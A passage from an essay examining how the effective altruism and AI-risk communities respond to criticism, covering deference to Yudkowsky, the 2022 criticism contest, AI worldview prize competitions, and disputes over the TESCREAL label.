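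The critics' best example is an entry in the 2022 criticism contest that warned of the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires like Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and the entry won nothing. A related comment gave further reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried, but it received many downvotes and its writer eventually deleted it. In hindsight, heeding these warnings could have helped the movement a great deal. But failing to win a prize is not retaliation, and using a pseudonym doesn't show that the author's fear was justified.

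The rest of ConcernedEAs' evidence was thinner. They said that superiors had softly censored people for deep critiques and that grantmakers had dismissed scientific work because the researchers were not aligned enough, but they gave no names or details that others could check. They also described deep critiques only by a loose list of typical features. Thorstad's criticism of longtermism seems deep, yet effective altruists fund him. ConcernedEAs could answer that his criticism is shallow because he writes in the movement's own style. But if every critic who gets a hearing is shallow by definition, no evidence could count against their claim. A more testable claim would be that critics are penalised more for their tone and politics than for how much of the movement's thinking they reject.

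### What silence shows

People may keep quiet because they fear losing a grant or because they have nothing to complain about, and a shortage of signed complaints does not show which reason is more common. Cremer asked people who believe the movement is healthy to explain why its members would not criticise it publicly, but an outsider who sees only the silence cannot assume that members are withholding criticism. Other critics may have left. A commenter on the LessWrong link-post to an essay about Yudkowsky suggested that researchers who disagree with him generally do not bother to engage with him or the communities around him. If so, a forum can look united because the people who disagree do not take part in it.

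At least some existential-risk researchers were evidently afraid to criticise openly between 2021 and 2023. Some privately thanked a critic for taking a risk they would not take, and some spent months of unpaid work on an anonymous complaint. This does not show how many were afraid, or whether any funder would really have punished them. Researchers could anonymously survey grant recipients about whether they had held back a criticism, what it was about and what they thought would happen if they published it. Answers from people who had never complained would be more informative than another complainant's testimonial.

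The discussion under Cremer's post also suggests how critics could lose funding without anyone trying to suppress them. One participant argued that funding is a privilege, that people who consistently make bad arguments should eventually lose it, and that this should happen sooner if their arguments harm effective altruist causes. The participant was speaking generally and denied that the paper justified any such cut. Others objected that funders find it hard to separate bad work from work they disagree with. Both points are sound, but a junior researcher who read the exchange would have had a reason to stay quiet even if every grantmaker was honest. More independent funders would help, because one refusal would matter less and several refusals would be better evidence that the work was poor.

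### Deference to Yudkowsky

Deference can also keep people from dissenting, though it is often sensible. *The problem of graceful deference*, a LessWrong essay, argues that a person can become an expert on almost any small set of questions, but not on most of the questions that matter to them. But many people may borrow a belief from the same source and then mistake their agreement for independent support.

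In 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong essay, known as "Death with Dignity", that presented humanity's destruction by AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, worried that newcomers were accepting this because of who had written it. He thought AI risk deserved very serious attention, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single-digit percentages. But he argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other clever people who had spent a long time on the subject.

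Garfinkel's case rested on Yudkowsky's record. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, creating an AI that would rewrite itself and quickly become enormously powerful. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps, and had relied too much on theorems about rational choice that imply little about how AI systems will behave. He found no sign that Yudkowsky had publicly drawn lessons from these mistakes.

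Garfinkel admitted that he had picked these examples because they looked bad. A reader on LessWrong asked why he would knowingly publish something misleading. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's school essays. He said that Yudkowsky had disowned his early work long ago, and that he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. Habryka also thought Yudkowsky was right in the disputed cases, and people can't reasonably be expected to admit errors they don't believe they made. Another commenter replied that a failed prediction stays on a person's record even after they disown it. That is true, but a forecast made at 20 is weak evidence about someone in his forties. Garfinkel answered that very few 20-year-olds found an organisation because they expect a new technology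 to kill everyone, and that Yudkowsky was now making a strikingly similar prediction.

Richard Ngo raised a better objection, arguing that people who open up a new subject make mistakes that cautious latecomers avoid, so a mixed record is "the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for this and still take Yudkowsky's general picture seriously. The writer Gwern added that many researchers had moved toward Yudkowsky's views since the 1990s, which ought to count in his favour. Garfinkel replied that people can move toward someone's view even if that person was badly overconfident. For example, suppose someone in 2020 had put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%, and others had raised their much lower estimates after Russia invaded Ukraine. The 50% estimate could still have been far too high.

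The exact number can greatly affect funding decisions, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed in the same discussion. If AI is going to kill everyone anyway, preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction does not save humanity. A 99.99% chance of doom from AI therefore reduces the expected value of such work by a factor of 10,000, while a 50% chance reduces it by half. Shah had the 99.99% figure second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95%, which would still reduce the value twentyfold. Ngo thought funders should divide their money among several worldviews instead of basing every decision on one person's probability.

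Participants also disagreed about how much people deferred to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel took the strong reaction to "Death with Dignity" as evidence of deference, because the essay contained few new arguments. One defender replied that Yudkowsky had already explained his reasons in hundreds of thousands of words. Another participant doubted that many readers had finished those long, poorly organised discussions. A newcomer to the movement had assumed that people did not challenge Yudkowsky's predictions because they revered him, while others said they had learned to think in probabilities from other writers and owed him little. His influence was probably strong in some circles and slight in others. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had never asked for deference and had often warned against it.

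Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to support the post's main claim, and said he might drop the example about rational choice. He still believed that people deferred to Yudkowsky and that the records of influential thinkers should be discussed in public.

The forecasts for 2010 were wrong. As of late 2026, the prediction that advanced AI would come from a basement project looks wrong too, since the leading systems come from large companies with enormous amounts of computing power and data. By 2022, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thought that events fitted Hanson's expectations better on how gradual and widespread progress would be, but that Hanson's forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive looked bad. Rapid progress since then has made those forecasts look worse. It has not settled whether a sudden jump is still to come, or how likely AI is to kill everyone,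 the estimate that most worried Garfinkel.

The episode is a mostly encouraging example of how the community handles dissent. One commenter was surprised that the forum's rules allowed the post, but others defended it. Habryka corrected his summary of Christiano's view after Christiano objected. Yet Garfinkel was criticising Yudkowsky, an admired writer, and he named researchers at Open Philanthropy, the field's main source of money, among the people whose estimates deserved as much weight as Yudkowsky's. A critic of Open Philanthropy could not count on the same reception.

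### Whether the leading ideas are carefully vetted

Deference would be less worrying if the people at the top had checked their ideas thoroughly. *Effective altruism has very good epistemics* (2026), an essay by a blogger who now works for the research organisation Forethought, argues that they have. He used to wonder whether effective altruists had studied the matter enough before deciding that AI was a major existential risk, but getting to know the movement's leaders reassured him. He writes that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* took more than a decade of full-time work, and that many clever people discussed its ideas before any became public. He adds that effective altruists worried about AI and pandemics when most people did not, and that they reject popular claims about AI's water use even though those claims would help people who want to slow AI down.

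Private discussion of this kind can catch many mistakes, and the blogger has seen more of it than an outsider could. But he admires the people he is describing, and ConcernedEAs complained that such people are too alike to catch the errors they share. The blogger also advises readers to treat remarks by MacAskill or the philosopher Toby Ord in a talk as an expert's considered conclusions, and is glad that he does not have to rank existential threats by himself. A listener who defers in this way cannot tell which remarks were carefully checked.

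The blogger's evidence from past predictions is more persuasive. Effective altruists were right that AI would become important, but that does not show they are right about how likely it is to cause extinction. He also counts the spread of longtermism among effective altruists as a success, and a commenter objected that this assumes longtermism is true. He concedes that effective altruists have taken "an unfortunate number of implausible beliefs" from the rationalists and hold them with extreme confidence, but he does not say which beliefs he means or whether any concern AI.

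## Paid criticism and replies to hostile critics

Effective altruists have also offered prizes for criticism of their movement. *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) invited critical essays from anyone, inside or outside the movement. The organisers worried that the habit of questioning might give way to too much deference, and they hoped outside experts would enter. They had at least $100,000 for prizes, and said they might award another $100,000 for a piece likely to change the movement's course significantly. The money came from FTX's philanthropic fund.

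### What the 2022 contest rewarded

Three of the ten judges first named worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism or sat on its board, and a fourth was chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. At least two judges read every entry, and some recused themselves when a piece criticised an organisation they belonged to.

The contest drew 341 entries, and the judges gave $120,000 to 31 of them. Nobody won the extra $100,000. The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates, a relative outsider who had rebuilt the model GiveWell uses to compare charities and found that it lacked a proper analysis of uncertainty. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for her critique of Cotra's report on AI timelines. Lukas Gloor also won $20,000, for an essay on population ethics which argued that morality requires everyone not to be a jerk but leaves much of the rest to individual choice. Several of the $5,000 prizes went to critics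 of particular organisations, including one who argued that the $200 million Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform was less effective than its global health grants.

At least one prize-winning criticism changed an organisation's estimates. The entry, which won $1,000, argued that GiveWell had not allowed enough for the benefits of deworming children to fade over time. GiveWell agreed that a correction would make deworming look less cost-effective, and calculated that making it earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. This criticism passes the test of revision, but it concerned global health, where organisations can check estimates against data far more easily than they can for AI catastrophe.

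One judge, who read 170 entries, was disappointed by the academics. Almost all their papers addressed the movement as it had been around 2015, before its turn to longtermism, and some criticised only Peter Singer's work from 2009. The judge also noticed critics repeating points made as early as 2011, and admitted this might mean either that critics did not read or that effective altruists did not respond. The judge thought outsiders had always been right that the choice between causes depends on very uncertain philosophical questions, and added that most effective altruists did not act as if they knew this.

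Another judge, a leftist who rejects consequentialism, thought important kinds of criticism were missing and wanted more work by well-informed socialists and anarchists. Effective altruism's loudest online critics had not entered, perhaps because people who want the movement to disappear have no reason to improve it. This judge liked Michael Nielsen's suggestion of a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism. Such a panel would probably have chosen different winners, and the organisers could have learned from the differences.

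The pseudonymous entry about Bankman-Fried's money, submitted before FTX collapsed that November, would have been a good test for a second panel. Its author argued that a movement that depends on a few very rich donors has an incentive to adopt opinions that suit them, and noted that 80,000 Hours had covered Bankman-Fried very favourably despite the conflict of interest created by his donations to the movement. One judge later listed the piece among those that deserved attention but had not been selected, saying that it raised an important risk apparently new to the Forum.

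The entry did not predict fraud, so the judges did not overlook a warning of it. But Bankman-Fried's fund was paying for the prizes, a conflict of interest that no judge could remove by recusing themselves. The rules may also have discouraged sharper questions, because they cautioned entrants against criticising a particular person's actions or motives, especially without asking that person first. Organisers have good reason to discourage personal attacks, but in 2022 the movement needed someone to question Bankman-Fried's actions.

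### Mowshowitz and Alexander on easy criticism

Mowshowitz had complained before the deadline that the announcement discouraged the most important kind of criticism. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought it treated as settled, and argued that effective altruists wanted criticism of their tactics and, for the most part, their strategy, but only within that framework. He particularly disliked the request for constructive criticism. A red team's job is to find where a plan will fail, and people who must also propose a solution may not mention problems that are hard to solve. He wanted judges to consider only whether an entry had changed their minds.

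He granted that a literal reading of the rules did not support him, since they allowed entrants to point out a problem without solving it. He based his case on the impression the wording gave. The judges awarded his essay $1,000, although many of them disagreed with it. He later called the essay largely a failed experiment that had not changed minds, and joked that winning a lesser prize had in a sense proved its point.

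The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took nearly the opposite view in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*. He thought people would accuse effective altruists of welcoming only superficial criticism whether or not it was true, so readers should be suspicious of the accusation. He wrote that psychiatrists happily agree that their field is racist and ignores the evils of capitalism, but get annoyed when asked why they prescribe one form of ketamine instead of another. The broad criticism accuses nobody in particular and requires little of anyone, while the specific one implies that the psychiatrist may be failing patients. Alexander thought the essay on criminal justice grants had upset people in the same way. He added that scientists tend to find new frameworks through small, exact anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury, rather than through general complaints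 about the old framework.

Votes on the EA Forum gave some support to his theory that people in power find sweeping criticism more comfortable than specific criticism. A broad case against the way effective altruists approach development aid had received 389 upvotes, when a careful post by a community leader typically got 25 to 50. The contest results fit his theory less well, because two of the three top awards went to detailed examinations of particular models, and the criminal justice essay won $5,000. Mowshowitz's prediction fit the results better. One Forum writer later counted only four of the 31 winners as criticism of effective altruism itself, though that count leaves out Gloor, who challenged the way many effective altruists think about ethics. A judge suggested the more innocent explanation that few entrants manage both to attack foundations and to work out practical recommendations,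 because each takes a lot of effort.

Alexander could reply that people sometimes reward criticism that hurts them. He was also right that specific criticism is easier to act on, as GiveWell's response on deworming shows. The entry about Bankman-Fried was also fairly specific and won nothing, but one losing entry is not enough evidence that the judges were protecting a donor. They gave a prize to an attack on Open Philanthropy, an even more important donor.

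### Prizes for changing funders' minds about AI

In September 2022, the FTX fund offered much larger sums for arguments about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, wrote that it was really possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow". He published his probabilities for three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant, roughly, AI that would transform the world as much as cheap software able to do any human job. Anyone whose published analysis changed one of these probabilities enough would win a prize.

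| Claim | Starting estimate | Change that would win $500,000 | Change that would win $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | Down to 7% or up to 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | Down to 10% or up to 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | Down to 30% | None offered |

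The fund also offered $200,000 prizes for outstanding work that did not reach these thresholds, and smaller awards starting at $15,000. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. The fund therefore planned to have independent superforecasters review some entries and recommend prizes for any it had wrongly passed over.

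This was an unusually direct test of whether the fund would revise its views, because it would pay the largest prizes only if it changed an estimate, and it said such a change would affect how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. But it would not explain its decisions on individual entries. The prizes also focused on how likely catastrophe was and when AGI would arrive. A commenter who worked in the field pointed out that persuading the fund it was working on the wrong parts of the problem would win nothing, and thanked Beckstead for confirming this.

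The fund's willingness to pay was never tested, because its staff resigned and FTX filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead wrote that entrants were now very unlikely to receive any money. In the Forum thread *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced*, one person who had already put considerable time into an entry said that winning the $1.5 million had always seemed very unlikely and that the smaller prizes were the realistic incentive.

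Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023. Its organiser, Schukraft, reported 135 entries and six winners, who shared $225,000 (*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Most of the winners argued that the danger was smaller or further away than Open Philanthropy believed. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for an argument based on interest rates. They argued that people who expect AI to make them very rich, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher rates. Rates were too low to suggest that markets expected either outcome within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution gives no evidence that an AI's abilities would suddenly outrun its good behaviour. Another winner put the chance of deceptive alignment arising by default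 below 1%.

Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament when it took place, but had since recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

When a Forum user asked how much the winning entries had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that he would not interpret them as having moved the judges "a ton". He said the staff held a range of opinions, and that a contest for challenges to their worldview would naturally produce winners more sceptical than they were. Other users wanted to know which arguments had persuaded anyone. One was upset that the results made Open Philanthropy look less worried about AI just as the problem was becoming urgent. Another, who had published a rebuttal of the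 essay on interest rates, could not see why that essay had placed so highly.

Schukraft's answer could mean that the judges were closed-minded, that the arguments were weak, or that the arguments were good but the judges had already taken them into account. Schukraft had said the judges sometimes rewarded an entry for stating an argument clearly even though they rejected its conclusion. Estimates had barely moved in the forecasting tournament either, and judges who kept to fairly short timelines in 2023 may have been right.

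The winners were paid well for their criticism, but they could not learn from the announcement which of their arguments the judges had accepted. The judges could have made their reasoning easier to assess by publishing their estimates from before and after the contest and briefly explaining where each winning argument fell short. Carlsmith's reviewers had already shown how useful such numbers can be.

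### The dispute over TESCREAL

Critics who reject the whole movement have little interest in prizes for improving it. Two of the best known are Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope that humans or their successors will spread through space, and singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

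In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres asked why so many people want to build AGI. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they answered that the values behind this goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They argued that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of the early eugenicists persist in the movements that promote AGI. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, centres her summary on the paper's engineering argument that nobody can properly test whether AGI is safe, because it has no defined purpose. Gebru and Torres would prefer developers to build systems with a clear and limited use, which engineers can test.

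Someone could accept the argument about testing and reject the history, or the reverse. Many people in the AI-risk community would agree that nobody knows how to make AGI safe, and Torres and Yudkowsky both want to halt research on advanced AI. The two sides disagree much more about why people want AGI and whether safe AGI would be worth having.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan granted that the label can help outsiders notice shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, but both believe that human minds are not unique and that AI will strongly influence the future. Brennan mainly objected that Torres often writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven views holds them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also accused Torres of mistaking thought experiments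 for plans. Philosophers do discuss whether to kill a few people for a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction, but they generally treat this as a paradox to solve. Brennan thought the disagreement about priorities was mostly factual, because anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

These are real answers to Torres's popular essays against longtermism, Brennan's main target, but they do less to answer the paper's claims about eugenics and testing. Brennan also attacked Torres's own proposals. Torres had urged people to stop trying to control nature, and Brennan asked what would then happen to premature babies who need modern medicine. That is a fair question about Torres's alternative, but a flaw in the alternative would not show that Torres's criticisms of AGI are wrong.

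Torres responded to the charge of treating the bundle as a single ideology, though not necessarily to Brennan. In an FAQ published at about the same time, Torres wrote that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare do not count as TESCREALists. One Forum reader thought Brennan had described Torres's earlier usage fairly and that Torres was now being more careful. Torres also gave an interview to R. U. Sirius, a sceptical writer with long ties to transhumanism, who asked whether many people really believe the whole bundle.

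Other replies were about the label. In *Against TESCREALISM*, an effective altruist blogger argued that one can discredit anything by putting it in an arbitrary set with bad things. That is a good objection to guilt by association, but the set is not wholly arbitrary if, as Brennan accepted, many of its members share assumptions. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt, criticized the label from the left. They called it an excuse for "lazy scholarship and bad arguments" and compared the thinking behind it to a conspiracy theory. But they agreed that the philosophies it covers had flaws, and wanted a left-wing futurism that would address them. They were still arguing against the label on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

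Effective altruists had been answering Torres in detail for years before the paper appeared. *Response to Torres' ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a Forum post, conceded that Bostrom had once made his case in a very counterintuitive way, by weighing tiny reductions in existential risk against thousands of present lives. But longtermists do not need tiny probabilities. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and the post suggested that good policies might reduce it by 1% to 10%. If that means a proportional reduction, even the low figure would cut the risk by about 0.17 percentage points, or one chance in 600. This reply addresses Torres's argument directly, but it depends on Ord's estimate and on policies working as hoped. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* likewise answered two of Torres's essays objection by objection, for readers new to the subject.

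One reply, an anonymous Forum post, dealt with Torres's conduct rather than Torres's arguments. A commenter there thought people were right not to expect Torres's criticisms to have merit, and said the Forum had banned Torres. A ban would have kept Torres from answering on the site where effective altruists published many of their replies. Elsewhere on the Forum, another user argued that an aggressive critic can still make points worth thinking about.

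### Replies to *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*

The philosopher Alice Crary, Carol Adams and Lori Gruen edited *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a 2023 collection of essays against effective altruism. Most of it concerns charity and animal advocacy, so it says little about AI risk. Contributors complain that effective altruists favour projects whose results are easy to measure, and so draw money and attention away from animal sanctuaries, local groups and efforts to change society. Forum users organised a reading group on the book, which is more attention than most movements give to a book written against them.

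Chappell, who had also argued with Thorstad about the time of perils, responded to several objections of this kind in a paper for *Public Affairs Quarterly*. He argued that if critics' evidence suggests that working for social change would do more good than safer projects, effective altruist principles already recommend it, and if their evidence does not suggest this, they have no grounds for preferring it. This answers critics who think the principles rule out political work, but not those who complain that effective altruists measure the wrong things and so never see the evidence for such work. In his prize-winning essay, Nielsen called this kind of reply "EA judo", in which effective altruists treat a sound criticism as advice on how to do effective altruism better.

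Chappell has complained that the critics do not answer him either. He says he once asked Crary whether it was morally risky to discourage people from supporting effective altruist charities while children were dying of malaria, and that she would not seriously engage with the question. He also compared Wenar's attacks on GiveWell to bad arguments against vaccines, and says Wenar dismissed the comparison as extreme without answering it. His question to Crary was reasonable, since a critic who persuades donors to stop giving should consider who loses as a result. The vaccine comparison was more likely to start a quarrel about tone.

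The exchange was calmer when Chappell posted a draft of his paper on the Forum. In it, he criticised Mark Goldring of Oxfam, who had said that the charity should not work only in countries where schooling is cheap, such as Bangladesh, because that would abandon children in South Sudan. Chappell took this to imply that it did not matter how many children went without help as long as some in each country received it. A commenter who rejects utilitarianism objected that Goldring cared about need, not about spreading money across countries. Chappell defended his reading but promised to reword the sentence, because it could suggest that Goldring saw no difference between saving one child in each country and saving ten. The commenter and another participant debated the point further and eventually agreed that helping fewer people can be reasonable when those people are worse off.
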